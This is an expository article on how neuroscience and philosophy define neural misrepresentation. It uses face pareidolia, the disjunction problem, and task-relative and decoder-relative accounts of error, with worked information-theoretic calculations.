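# Neural misrepresentation judged by task or by decoder rather than by the state of the world

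## Why carrying information is not enough for error

In neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, misrepresentation occurs when a state inside a brain or an artificial network presents the world as being some way that it is not. In face pareidolia, for example, a person sees a face in an object that has none, such as an electrical socket whose holes sit where eyes and a mouth would. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) asked twenty people to rate from 0 to 10 how easily they could see a face in each of 96 photographs. Human faces averaged 9.96, objects with an illusory face 6.27, and matched objects without one 0.70. Wardle and colleagues treat the illusion as a natural error of the brain's face-detection system.

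Most people would call it an error to see a face in a wall socket, since no face is there. It is harder to say what makes the brain state wrong. Light from the socket produced it through the same eye, nerve and cortex that process light from a real face, and all of them may have worked normally. Calling the state a mistake requires a standard, and the usual one is the state of the world. The brain state is about a face being present, and no face is present, so the state is false. Some neuroscientists and philosophers instead judge the state by whether it serves some task, or by whether a decoder of limited power reads it correctly. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by seven neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers, compares these two standards. Both start from a limitation of the tool neuroscientists use most often, the measurement of information.

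### Basic terms

A toy experiment from *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) is enough to illustrate the definitions. A participant looks at apples, the experimenters record brain activity, and the participant decides whether to eat.

An internal state is a measurable condition of a brain or artificial network, such as the firing rates of a hundred neurons while a participant looks at an apple. An internal state may or may not be a representation. The content of a representation is what it is about or what it presents as true. If a pattern of firing represents the apple as ripe, its content is that the apple is ripe.

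An encoder is the process that leads from the world to the internal state, such as the eye and visual pathway that turn light from the apple into firing. A decoder takes an internal state and produces an estimate, a category or an action. The motor system that turns firing into a reach is a decoder, and so is a computer program that guesses from a brain scan whether the apple was ripe. A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed weight and adds up the products. To classify, it compares the sum with a threshold. If two neurons fire at 30 and 10 spikes per second, their weights are 1 and −1, and the threshold is zero, then the sum is 20 and the answer is "ripe". Pohl and colleagues explain that researchers often use only linear decoders because they assume a single downstream neuron or layer could do the same sum.

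An internal state carries information about a feature of the world when the two are statistically dependent, so that observing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. If a neuron fires faster for ripe apples, its rate carries information about ripeness. The standard measure is mutual information:

I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r)

Here s is the feature, r is the internal state, and H(s) is the entropy of s, or the uncertainty about s before observing r. It equals −Σ p(sᵢ) log p(sᵢ), summed over the possible values of s. H(s | r) is the average uncertainty about s that remains after observing r. If s is whether an apple is ripe, and half the apples are ripe, H(s) is 1 bit. A state that always distinguished ripe apples from unripe ones would carry 1 bit of information about ripeness, and a state independent of ripeness would carry none.

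The formula for mutual information has no term for a goal, a user or a decoder. It is also symmetric, so the apple's ripeness carries exactly as much information about the neuron's firing as the firing does about the ripeness. Representation is not symmetric, since nobody thinks the apple represents the neuron.

### The disjunction problem

Philosophers have tried to explain content in terms of information or the closely related notion of causation. The simplest proposal is that a state means whatever reliably causes it. The best-known objection to this proposal comes from a 1984 essay by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*.

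1. Dogs reliably trigger a certain brain state, X, in some person. By the proposal, X means "dog".
2. One evening a fox, far off and in poor light, also triggers X.
3. We want to say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog. That requires X to go on meaning "dog" when a fox sets it off.
4. But foxes in poor light are now among the triggers of X, so by the proposal X means "dog, or fox in poor light".
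5. The animal is a fox in poor light. X is therefore true of it, and there was no mistake.

This is called the disjunction problem, after the "or" in step 4. By the same argument, if faces and sockets both trigger a state, the state means "face or socket" and is never wrong about either. Cummins (1989) makes the general point in the chapter *Covariance II* of *Meaning and Mental Representation* that, for someone who holds the simple theory, any evidence of misrepresentation is better evidence that they had described the content wrongly.

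One can object that foxes trigger X only now and then, and that only reliable triggers should count. Cummins answers that any single mistake becomes reliable once we describe its circumstances in enough detail, because the same animal at the same distance in the same dusk would presumably set off the same state again. Cummins adds that some mistakes are regular anyway, since a person who takes shrews for mice may do it every time. Pareidolia looks like a regular mistake too, given that Wardle and colleagues picked out 32 objects and a group of strangers reported faces in them.

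Another reply, which the philosopher Dennis Stampe introduced in 1977, counts only what triggers X under normal conditions, with good light, a sensible distance and no drugs. This excludes the fox at dusk. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor asked why X should then mean "dog" and not "dog in good light at a sensible distance". The restriction also doesn't settle whether X means the dog or the image of the dog on the retina, since that image leads to X in perfect light too. The reply looks even weaker in the case of the socket, because people can see the face in it at arm's length in full daylight.

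A stricter notion of information makes error impossible by definition. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state, the probability that it is so is 1. He also took what a state means to be part of the information it carries, so whatever a state means is true. Dretske saw the difficulty and tried to require a perfect match only during a learning period, after which the state could occur even when what it meant was false. Cummins objects that creatures seem to learn to recognise things without ever getting them right every time. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that other notions of information need not be "factive", the philosophers' word for what applies only to truths.

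Statistical dependence is not factive. Firing that accompanies a face nine times in ten still carries information about faces, so the tenth case could be a mistake. But the same firing also carries information about sockets, and the mathematics does not favour faces. A state that occurs for every face and every socket, and for nothing else, completely settles whether a face or a socket is present but leaves some doubt about whether a face is present. By mutual information, "face or socket" is therefore a better candidate than "face" for what the state represents. Theories that try to derive error from statistics alone, such as Marius Usher's statistical referential theory of 2001, have to overcome this problem.

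Real recordings can be redescribed in the same way. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (Sharma, Vinken and colleagues, 2024) reports that face-selective cells in the macaque visual cortex respond to pareidolia images, but mostly because of the parts that serve as "eyes", and without needing the face-like layout on which human viewers rely. The recordings are consistent with the cells signalling faces and responding to these objects in error, but equally consistent with the cells signalling eye-like parts, in which case the response is correct.

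Better experiments would remove some of the ambiguity about what a state represents. In the apple example, a researcher who uses a variety that reddens as it ripens may mistake a response to colour for a response to ripeness, so Pohl and colleagues recommend a variety that can be ripe while still green. Such controls do not make error possible, however, because even when the experimenter knows everything that triggers the state, the simple theory counts all of it as the state's content.

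To solve the disjunction problem, a theory of content would have to do slightly more than explain false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the case of someone who hears "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question causes the thought, but the thought is not about the question, and the person believes nothing false. The theory must also exclude such triggers from the thought's content.

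Researchers who interpret artificial neural networks face the same problem. They commonly train a probe, a small decoder that predicts a feature from a network's internal activity. Suppose a pattern of activity tracks horses in pictures, but a picture of a cow at night also produces it. The network may have a horse detector that made a mistake, or a detector for horses and cows in the dark that is working correctly. The probe's errors don't settle which, because the researchers chose the labels that define those errors.

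Researchers disagree about whether a definition of representation for such networks must allow for error. Harding, in a 2023 paper on language processing, requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, at least in principle. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement, arguing that the same representation can lead to consistent success in one algorithm and consistent failure in another, so neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behaviour by itself. This is a reason to leave error out of a test for representations, but it does not provide a way to identify which of a network's states are wrong.

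### Prism glasses

The cases so far concern what a state is about. Baker and colleagues describe a case in which the mistake shows in behaviour. Two people look at the same scene, one of them through prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person with the glasses, at least at first, reaches to the left for things that are on the right. It is natural to say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet the visual states of both people depend on the scene to the same degree, so the amount of information they carry does not reveal the mistake.

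For illustration, let an object be on the left or the right with equal probability, so that H(s) is 1 bit, and let the visual state be one of two patterns, A or B. Without glasses, the object is on the left nine times in ten when A occurs, and on the right nine times in ten when B occurs. That leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about the object's location. The glasses reverse these pairings, but the state still carries about 0.53 bits, because mutual information depends on how much each pattern narrows down the location, not on which side it indicates. However, if the arm still reaches left whenever A occurs, those reaches now find the object one time in ten instead of nine.

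Information measures do detect one kind of inaccuracy, confusion, in which the same state occurs for different things. Pohl and colleagues define a state's sensitivity to a feature as I(s; r) divided by H(s), which ranges from 0 to 1. They mention people who are bad at telling trees apart and often mistake some other tree for a beech. Such people's states would have a low sensitivity to tree species. But sensitivity doesn't detect a consistent swap. If the patterns in the prism example corresponded perfectly to the two sides, sensitivity would be 1 with or without the glasses, even though someone wearing them would miss on every reach.

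A defender of the simple theory could say that pattern A now means "right", since that is what now triggers it, and that the wearer sees correctly and errs only in reaching. This is the disjunction manoeuvre again, except that the old meaning is replaced by a new one instead of being joined to it with an "or". The defender keeps the theory but can no longer say that the visual system got the locations wrong.

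### Representations as information, as usable and as used

Baker and colleagues sort how researchers talk about neural representation into three levels. At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2, the information must also be useful (relevant to some goal of the system), usable (in a format from which a specified kind of decoder could extract it), or both. The retina's output contains useful information about which objects are in view, but a linear decoder cannot extract it until later stages of vision have rearranged it. At Level 3, a state counts as a representation only if it has effects downstream. Researchers test for this by intervening, for instance by stimulating a motion-sensitive area of a monkey's brain and seeing whether the monkey's judgements of motion change.

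Baker and colleagues regard the levels as tools for different kinds of research and do not consider a higher level more correct. The higher levels are also not simply subsets of the lower ones. For example, activity that stands for a route an animal has never taken may be useful for planning, and so count at Level 2, while carrying no information about the present state of the world. In their informal poll at a 2024 conference, some visitors said they think about representations at a higher level than the one at which they publish, and none said the reverse.

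Level 1 provides no way to identify a misrepresentation, for the reasons given in the socket and prism glasses examples. At Level 3, researchers identify a misrepresentation by tracing an observed error in behaviour back to the state that caused it. Level 2 doesn't require an observed error, and it allows two standards of misrepresentation. On the usefulness-relative account, a state misrepresents when it fails the task that researchers take it to serve, as when the fusiform face area, a region of human visual cortex that responds strongly to faces, responds to a socket as it would to a person. On the format-relative account, a state misrepresents when a specified decoder of limited capacity, such as a linear one, gets the wrong answer from it, even if the state contains the information needed for the right one.

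## Misrepresentation as failure to serve a task

The usefulness-relative account adds a task to the description of a brain state. Baker and colleagues illustrate the account with a four-step argument about the fusiform face area (FFA).

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that sockets and other face-like objects produce exactly the same activity in the FFA as real faces do.
2. Considered only as information, this activity represents "face or face-like object", and the disjunction problem leaves no room for error.
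3. Now add a hypothesis about what the activity is useful for. Other people matter more to a human being than sockets do, so suppose that the activity serves the task "identify other humans".
4. For that task, the activity is useful as a sign that a face is present. When a socket produces it, no face is present and the activity fails to serve the task. It misrepresents the socket as a face.

Step 3 does not change the activity, its causes or the amount of information it carries. It adds a reason to prefer "face" to "face or socket" as the content, which the statistics alone could not provide.

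Failing at a task isn't enough for misrepresentation, since a heart that stops pumping fails at its task but doesn't misrepresent anything. In its strongest form, the account therefore needs three conditions. An internal state misrepresents, relative to a task, when (a) researchers take it to serve the task by carrying information about some feature, (b) it occurs in the form it typically has when that feature is present, and (c) the feature is absent. The task determines which feature to check for, such as a face, but whether (c) is met still depends on the state of the world.

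### Three notions of usefulness

"Useful" is an ambiguous word, and Baker and colleagues distinguish three notions of it: task-relevance, optimality and epistemic value.

Information is task-relevant if it bears on a particular task. For a rat in a maze, the layout of the walls is relevant and their texture usually isn't. But relevance depends on how we describe the task. If the rat's task is to find food rather than to solve the maze, texture may become relevant, because a rough wall might be climbable and offer a way out. Relevance also depends on the time scale, since learning a maze requires more knowledge of its overall structure than getting through it once. The body matters too, since a robot whose legs can cope with any ground may not need to represent its texture.

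Optimality is closeness to some theoretical ideal. One common ideal is that a state should contain all the information a task requires (sufficiency) and no other information (minimality). Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, show why minimality matters. Earlier researchers had taken an artificial network that estimated a hidden quantity from two noisy cues, frozen its internal layer, and attached that layer to a larger network that received a third cue. The larger network performed optimally, which seemed to show that the frozen layer represented how probable each value of the hidden quantity was. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a layer that copied its inputs would pass the same test. The trained networks failed when they also tested for minimality.

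A layer that copies its inputs falls short of this ideal, but it doesn't misrepresent anything. Optimality in this sense is a measure of a whole way of coding information. It doesn't show when a particular state is in error, so it is of little help with the socket.

A state has epistemic value if it contributes to knowledge. It must be capable of being true or false, which rules out nonsense such as "all blergs floop". True states are more useful than false ones, particularly if they fit with what the agent already knows. This standard can identify individual errors only once we know what the state means, so it presupposes the content that the argument is meant to establish. If activity in the fusiform face area (FFA) means "face or socket", for example, it is true of the socket and so not an epistemic error.

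The argument about the FFA therefore relies on task-relevance. This is narrower than practical benefit. Seeing a face in a socket costs a person nothing, and the response still fails to do what "identify other humans" requires on that occasion. (Whether a false state can be better for its owner than a true one is a separate problem.)

### Counting errors under two tasks

Imagine that 90 faces and 10 sockets all put the FFA in the same state, F. The number of errors depends on the task:

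| Task | Correct occurrences of F | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Find people | 90 | 10 |
| Find face-like patterns | 100 | 0 |

The brain and the world are the same in both rows. Similarly, a household alarm set off by burnt toast has made an error as a fire alarm but not as a smoke detector.

Errors are still a matter of fact once we have fixed the task and the feature, since anyone can count the sockets and find 10. Some tasks are also more plausible than others. If F served to find sockets, 90 of its 100 occurrences would be errors, and the hypothesis wouldn't help explain anything people do with their FFA.

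The task can't be chosen in the same way, by looking for the one that produces the fewest errors, because a task that includes every trigger of the state always produces zero errors. By that standard, "find face-like patterns" beats "find people" for the same reason that "face or socket" beat "face" as the content, so the disjunction problem recurs for tasks. Choosing "find people" needs a justification other than the number of errors. Baker and colleagues appeal to what is ecologically relevant to the organism, but they concede that this way of thinking about representations provides no method for settling disagreements over the task. Whether the organism itself could settle them is a further question.

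### How the face area actually responds to illusory faces

The premise that faces and sockets produce identical activity is hypothetical. Baker and colleagues note in their figure caption that Wardle and colleagues, from whom they took the face-like objects, did find differences in the FFA.

The FFA responds to illusory faces. *Neural mechanisms underlying visual pareidolia processing* cites several earlier studies that found this, including one in which the FFA was more active when people thought they saw faces than when they thought they saw letters. To find out how similar the responses to real and illusory faces are, Wardle and colleagues used the same 96 photographs that their raters had judged. A third showed real faces, a third showed objects with illusory faces, and a third showed objects of the same kinds that looked as similar as possible but had no illusory face.

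They recorded brain activity in two experiments. One used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows fairly precisely where activity occurs but not when. Its 16 participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds. The other used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head and can follow activity from one millisecond to the next. Its 22 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. In both experiments, participants had to report whether the picture was tilted slightly to the left or right.

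For the fMRI data, Wardle and colleagues trained a linear decoder to distinguish two kinds of picture using the pattern of activity in one brain region, then tested it on pictures not used in training. They did this for the FFA, the occipital face area, which is also face-selective, and two regions that respond preferentially to objects and to scenes.

- The decoder could distinguish human faces from illusory faces in all four regions. In the FFA the difference was very clear (p = 0.00004).
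- It could distinguish illusory faces from their partner objects only in the FFA (p = 0.015) and the occipital face area (p = 0.020). In the object region (p = 0.11) and the scene region (p = 0.40) it did not do so reliably.

In the two face-selective regions, illusory faces also produced patterns more like those for human faces than the partner objects did. The FFA's response to a face-like socket thus falls between its responses to a face and to an ordinary socket.

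The MEG data show that this changes quickly. By 130 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a decoder could distinguish all three kinds of picture. At about 160 milliseconds, activity across the brain was more face-like for the illusory faces than for their partners. By about 260 milliseconds, the response to illusory faces resembled the response to ordinary objects. Wardle and colleagues then compared the two sets of recordings, leaving out the human faces, and found that the pattern in the FFA matched the MEG pattern only at 160 and 175 milliseconds. They infer that the early face-like response probably originates in the FFA. They describe the sequence as a detection error that the brain rapidly resolves, although they note that people go on seeing the face for much longer.

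Condition (b) can be met even if the FFA responds to a face-like socket with a pattern of its own, because the condition doesn't require identical activity. Two human faces don't produce identical patterns either. The socket only has to produce some feature of the activity that typically goes with faces, and the early response at 160 milliseconds is a reasonable candidate. An opponent could say that the socket's pattern means neither "face" nor "ordinary object", and that nothing has gone wrong. Whether this is right depends on which differences between patterns we may ignore, and that is hard to say. A laboratory decoder may detect a difference that no process in the brain uses, so the answer depends partly on which processes use the FFA's activity.

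The participants' task in the experiment was to judge tilt, and for that task a response to faces was neither a success nor a failure. To call the FFA's response to the socket an error on this account, we have to assign the FFA a standing task that it has even while the participant is doing something else.

### Cao, Hacohen and the pragmatists

Several philosophers have developed versions of the idea that a representation should be judged by how well it serves a task. They disagree about where the task comes from and what counts as failing at it.

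Baker and colleagues, including the philosopher Rosa Cao, restrict which tasks can count, citing Cao's essay *Putting representations to use* (2022). On this view, scientists who describe a brain as having representations take those representations to be useful to, usable by or used by the brain itself. If an engineer built a device that counted sockets by scanning people's brains, that would not make counting sockets the task of the FFA.

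In the slides for a talk of the same year, Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, separates four things that people call representations:

- thoughts and experiences that belong to a whole person, who can introspect on them;
- patterns of neural activity that vary with something of interest;
- anything that plays a certain functional role, such as carrying information for a user;
- schemes that map a class of contents onto a class of physical configurations.

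Cao recommends asking, in each context, what we want the notion of representation for. The usefulness-relative account concerns the functional role, which should be kept separate from the person's experience. In pareidolia, for example, the experience of a face continues after the brain's early face-like response has ended. Someone who says that "the brain misrepresents the socket" could mean either. On a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), Cao was happy for neuroscientists to keep using the word for things that have little to do with mental representations, but objected to equivocating between the two and then pretending to have an explanation. According to one of the slides, not every useful biological process involves representations, which is another reason to keep condition (a).

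Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, offers something closer to a definition. It begins with an idea that many philosophers share, that to represent X is to have the function of tracking X. Tracking is some causal or informational relation that leaves no room for mistakes by itself, so the possibility of error has to come from the function. Most theories of this kind explain functions by history, for example by what natural selection favoured. Hacohen instead uses a notion of function that Robert Cummins proposed in 1975. A neural component represents X, relative to a neuroscientific explanation of some capacity, if

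1. the component is capable of tracking X, and
2. the explanation adequately accounts for the capacity, in part by appealing to the component's ability to track X.

Hacohen's main example is the reflex that keeps our gaze steady while our head moves. Nerve fibres from the inner ear fire at a rate that varies with the velocity of the head and with the velocity of the fluid in the ear's canals. The reflex depends on that fluid too, so choosing to study the reflex doesn't settle whether the fibres represent the movement of the head or of the fluid. Hacohen argues that they represent the movement of the head, because we explain the reflex by their ability to track the head.

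The same component can have different contents relative to different explanations. Hacohen mentions neurons in the primary visual cortex that help both to detect the orientation of lines and to judge contrast. We can extend this to the FFA. Its response to a socket would be a failure in an explanation of how people find each other in a crowd, where it would track faces, but a success in an explanation of how people read emoticons and cartoons, where it would track face-like patterns. People have both capacities, so the two rows of the table above need not conflict.

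The philosopher Justin Garson objects that such accounts reduce dysfunction to a component's not doing what we want, and that wanting retractable claws doesn't make anyone's hands defective. Hacohen replies that scientists can't assign functions as they please. They have to show that at least some components of the type have the relevant ability, and that this ability helps explain something the larger system really does. The claws example fails this test because no adequate explanation of a human capacity appeals to claws.

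Applying the account to pareidolia raises a harder problem. Hacohen defines misrepresentation as a malfunction, in which one instance of a type fails to do what the explanation says the type does. The example is a person with a faulty nerve, whose inner-ear fibres don't track head velocity. Pareidolia, however, occurs in healthy people. If the instances are individual people's FFAs, none is faulty, so there is no misrepresentation. The account covers the socket only if the instances are individual responses, so that we judge the response to the socket against other occurrences of the same state. That seems a natural extension, but it goes beyond Hacohen's example.

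Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, goes further and gives up truth as the basic standard. Pesonen starts from scientific models, which are often useful even though they are literally false descriptions of their targets. Many philosophers of science therefore judge a model by whether it is adequate for a purpose. Almost anything can serve as a model. With a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug on a table, we can show someone the relative positions of Vilnius, Kaunas and Klaipėda, and it would be odd to ask whether the pepper mill really represents Kaunas. Pesonen applies this to mental models, the knowledge structures with which we simulate and anticipate situations. Their function is to support inferences that help us reach our goals, so their accuracy matters to the extent that those goals require it.

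A view like this needs some way to tell correct inferences from incorrect ones, and Pesonen proposes prediction. The brain uses a model to generate expectations, compares them with what it observes, and replaces the model if its predictions keep failing. Someone who takes a shape in a dark hallway for a person will expect it to move or answer, and the expectation fails when it does neither. This kind of error is a mismatch between inferences and observations and, as Pesonen points out, does not involve comparing the model directly with the world.

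Pesonen's account differs from the argument about the FFA in two ways. First, a person who glances at a socket, sees a face and walks on may never form an expectation that fails, so Pesonen's mechanism detects no error even though the state has failed at the task "identify other humans". Second, Pesonen treats the whole model as the basic unit of representation, so it may make little sense to ask whether a response in the FFA, taken alone, misrepresents anything. The pragmatist standard fits planning and reasoning better than a quarter of a second of activity in one part of the visual cortex.

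### Error or imperfect selectivity

Many neuroscientists would object that the FFA's response to the socket shows only imperfect selectivity, not error. A neuron that responds most strongly to vertical lines also responds weakly to tilted ones, and nobody calls that a mistake. *Commentary on Favela and Machery* discusses a survey in which neuroscientists and psychologists were comparatively unwilling to attribute error to brain activity, which is some evidence that researchers think this way.

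We can state the objection precisely with the framework of Pohl and colleagues, who describe the evidence for a representation along four dimensions. Here s and r are again the feature of interest and the internal state, and n is some other feature. Sensitivity, I(s; r) / H(s), was low in people who confuse species of tree. Specificity, I(s; r) / H(r), is the share of the state's variability that s accounts for. Invariance, 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s), is high if n makes no difference to the state once we hold s fixed. Functionality is whether the brain uses the state's information about s, which is a causal question that we can't answer with these formulas.

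Suppose the 90 faces and 10 sockets that produce state F are joined by 100 plain objects that produce a different state, N. If the feature is whether a face is present, H(s) is 0.99 bits, H(r) is 1 bit, and the state carries 0.76 bits of information about the feature. Specificity and sensitivity are therefore both 0.76. Both would have been 1 if the sockets had produced N like the other objects. Pohl and colleagues warn against confusing this kind of specificity with that of a medical test, which is the share of negative cases correctly classified as negative. Here that would be 100 out of 110, or 0.91.

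If the feature is instead whether a face-like pattern is present, sensitivity and specificity are both 1. The hypothesis that the state represents faces does especially badly on invariance. Among pictures without faces, the presence of a face-like pattern completely determines whether the FFA is in state F or N, so invariance to such patterns is 0. The objector's description, that the FFA detects face-like patterns perfectly, is therefore better on the three statistical dimensions.

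The best reply is that selectivity and error are different, so finding one doesn't exclude the other. Specificity describes how a state behaves over a set of stimuli, whereas an error happens on one occasion. If we show the FFA one socket instead of ten, its specificity for faces rises from 0.76 to 0.96, but its response to that socket is as right or wrong as it was before.

Specificity can also be low when there are no errors. Suppose an FFA responds to every face, and nothing else, with one of two patterns, F1 or F2, chosen at random. It makes no mistakes about whether a face is present. Yet its specificity for faces is only 0.69, lower than that of the FFA that responds to ten sockets, because the random choice between F1 and F2 adds variability unrelated to the presence of a face. So an error can't be defined as a reduction in specificity.

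Pohl and colleagues leave room for individual errors. They say that if a participant reports 25 degrees for a line that leans 30, we should expect to explain the error either by a neural state that misrepresented the line as leaning 25 degrees or by interference at some later stage. But to say that a state represents 25 degrees, researchers need a model of the neural code that assigns an estimate to each pattern of activity. In their view, such a model has to capture how later processes in the brain read the state, so the content depends on functionality as well as the statistics.

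Wardle and colleagues interpret their results as the work of a broadly tuned detector, which misses few faces but produces more false alarms. Such a detector may serve the task of finding people very well over a lifetime, but it still fails at that task whenever it responds to a socket.

The objector can still say that the FFA correctly signals a face-like pattern, and that any mistake occurs later, when some other process treats the pattern as a person. Counting responses can't rule this out, because it depends on how the rest of the brain uses the FFA. Baker and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence. Electrical stimulation of the FFA makes people see something face-like, which we would expect whether it signals faces or face-like patterns. Damage to the FFA impairs the recognition of faces and spares other visual abilities. This is some evidence that the brain uses the region to deal with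 people, and so that its task is "identify other humans" rather than "find face-like patterns". It is not conclusive, since a region that detected face-like patterns would also be useful for recognising faces.

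## Misrepresentation as failure of a limited decoder

The argument about the FFA assumed that faces and sockets produce the same activity. To illustrate the format-relative account, Baker and colleagues assume instead that the activity differs. They draw the possible patterns of activity as points in a space, with those for faces in one region and those for face-like objects in another. The regions don't overlap, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could always tell faces from face-like objects. A linear decoder can only cut the space in two with a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two neurons), and even the best line leaves some patterns on the wrong side. Baker and colleagues say that these mistakes "may be considered misrepresentations".

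Suppose a single neuron fires at 20 spikes per second for plain objects, 40 for faces and 60 for sockets, and that it responds to 100 plain objects, 90 faces and 10 sockets. Its rate always determines whether a face is present, so a decoder with two thresholds could answer "face" for rates between 30 and 50 and never be wrong. A linear decoder has only one threshold. It does best by answering "face" for every rate above 30, which classifies all the faces and plain objects correctly but mistakes all ten sockets for faces. Every other option makes at least 90 errors.

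On the format-relative account, the neuron's response to a socket misrepresents it as a face. The state of the world still matters, because the decoder's answer is wrong only if no face is present. The decoder determines the content of the response, which is about a face because the decoder produces "face" from it. Baker and colleagues add the condition that researchers must suppose the system itself uses a decoder of this limited kind. Otherwise, the mistakes are only errors in the laboratory's software.

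The example also shows that the misrepresented states depend on the mix of objects, which the account doesn't specify. If the neuron responds to 10 faces and 90 sockets, the best linear decoder never answers "face", because it then makes only 10 errors. The misrepresented states are now the ones that faces produce, although the neuron responds to each kind of object exactly as before.

Whether a response counts as an error also depends on which feature the decoder is supposed to detect, just as it depends on the task in the usefulness-relative account. If the feature is face-like patterns, a threshold of 30 is always right and responses to sockets are no longer errors. So a limited decoder doesn't solve the disjunction problem by itself, and the account still needs a reason to prefer faces as the feature.

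### Explicit information

Neuroscientists usually take the limited decoder to be linear. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, define an explicit representation as one whose format allows biological neurons to decode the content in a single step. A single neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum, so researchers often call information explicit in a population of neurons if a linear decoder can extract it. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen point out that this usage tacitly assumes that downstream neurons use the information.

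Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, treat a decoder as a neuron, with its weights as the strengths of incoming synapses and its output as the firing rate. They penalise large weights because strong synapses take resources to build and maintain, and they penalise high output because firing takes energy. Linear decoders also have a practical advantage, since complex decoders can require prohibitive amounts of data.

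The decoder has to be limited in some way. A large enough network of neurons could in principle extract everything that a population encodes. If we allowed such a network as the decoder, the only errors left would be those in which the same state occurs for different things. Limiting each decoder separately isn't enough, because a hundred linear decoders could each copy one of a hundred neurons and together pass on the whole code unchanged. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen therefore exclude information that becomes available only when we combine the decoders' outputs.

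### The retina and the encrypted file

A linear decoder can't extract the identity of objects from the retina's output, but Baker and colleagues observe that the rest of a person's visual system can. By that standard, the retina represents objects, but only for its owner. An eavesdropper with access to the optic nerve but limited computing power couldn't identify them. Baker and colleagues compare the retina's output to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key and the means to use it.

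In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) tested how well new decoders could reuse what an artificial network had learned. They reversibly changed the coordinates of the network's internal states. When the change differed from one sample to the next, the reuse score fell from 0.4096 to 0.0154. It returned to 0.4096 when they undid the changes. An unrestricted decoder could compensate for a single change applied to every sample by incorporating the reverse change. But when each sample has a different change, no common rule can interpret them all without knowing which change applies.

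It therefore makes no sense to call a format usable, or on this account to call a state a misrepresentation, without naming a decoder. A linear decoder would often get objects wrong from the retina's output, but it is more natural to say that the retina doesn't represent objects in a linear format at all than that it misrepresents most of what we look at. Baker and colleagues speak of misrepresentation when a decoder mishandles an "edge-case instance", which suggests that the decoder must handle ordinary cases correctly. The account therefore needs a minimum success rate, and it isn't obvious where to set it.

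### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to measure how much information a limited decoder can extract from its input, X, about what it has to predict, Y. For neural misrepresentation, X is an internal state and Y is a feature of the world, such as whether a face is present.

The decoder gives a probability for each possible answer instead of a single answer. We write f[x](y) for the probability that decoder f assigns to y when its input is x. Its log loss is −log₂ f[x](y), where y is the true answer. The loss is 0 if this probability is 1, and 1 bit if it is ½. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

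Next we choose a family of decoders, V, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family achieves:

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], over all f in V

Here E is the average over the cases that occur. "Inf" is the greatest lower bound, which matters when decoders can come as close as we like to some loss without reaching it. To measure how well the family does without the state, we give the decoder an empty input, ∅:

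H_V(Y | ∅) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](y)], over all f in V

Usable information is the difference between the two:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues require that the family V include decoders that ignore their input, so seeing the state can never make the best decoder worse on average. Usable information is therefore never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. For one family of linear decoders that predict a continuous quantity, it equals the variance the decoder explains. Dividing that variance by the total variance gives one of the most common scores in neuroscience.

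Unlike mutual information, usable information is not symmetric. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and for a decoder with limited computing power, there is much more usable information in the easy direction. This answers the objection that information is symmetric and representation is not, but only formally, because the direction in which prediction is easier need not be the direction of representation. For example, it may be easier to predict a neuron's firing from an apple than to predict the apple from the firing, even though the neuron represents the apple.

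We can calculate usable information for the neuron that fires at 20, 40 or 60 spikes per second. Let V be the linear-logistic decoders, which take a weighted sum and convert it to a probability with an S-shaped curve. Without the state, the best forecast is that a face is present with probability 0.45, because 90 of the 200 objects are faces, and the average loss is 0.99 bits. With the state, the best decoder in V reduces the loss to 0.58 bits, so the usable information is about 0.41 bits. The Shannon information is 0.99 bits, because the firing rate always determines whether a face is present. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a state may carry a lot of information about a feature, but in such a nonlinear form that little of it is usable.

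### How processing can add usable information

By the data processing inequality, no computation on X can increase its Shannon information about Y. That is, for any function t, I(t(X); Y) is at most I(X; Y). Computation can, however, increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. The encrypted text and the plain text carry the same Shannon information about any question, because unlimited computation could recover either from the other. But a program that classifies ordinary English can extract almost nothing from the encrypted text and a good deal from the plain text.

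Processing the neuron's firing rate has the same effect. Suppose the next stage of the brain computes how far the rate is from 40. The result is 20 for plain objects, 0 for faces and 20 for sockets. A single threshold at 10 now separates the faces from everything else, and usable information rises from 0.41 to 0.99 bits. Yet the new number contains less information about the objects overall, because it no longer distinguishes sockets from plain objects.

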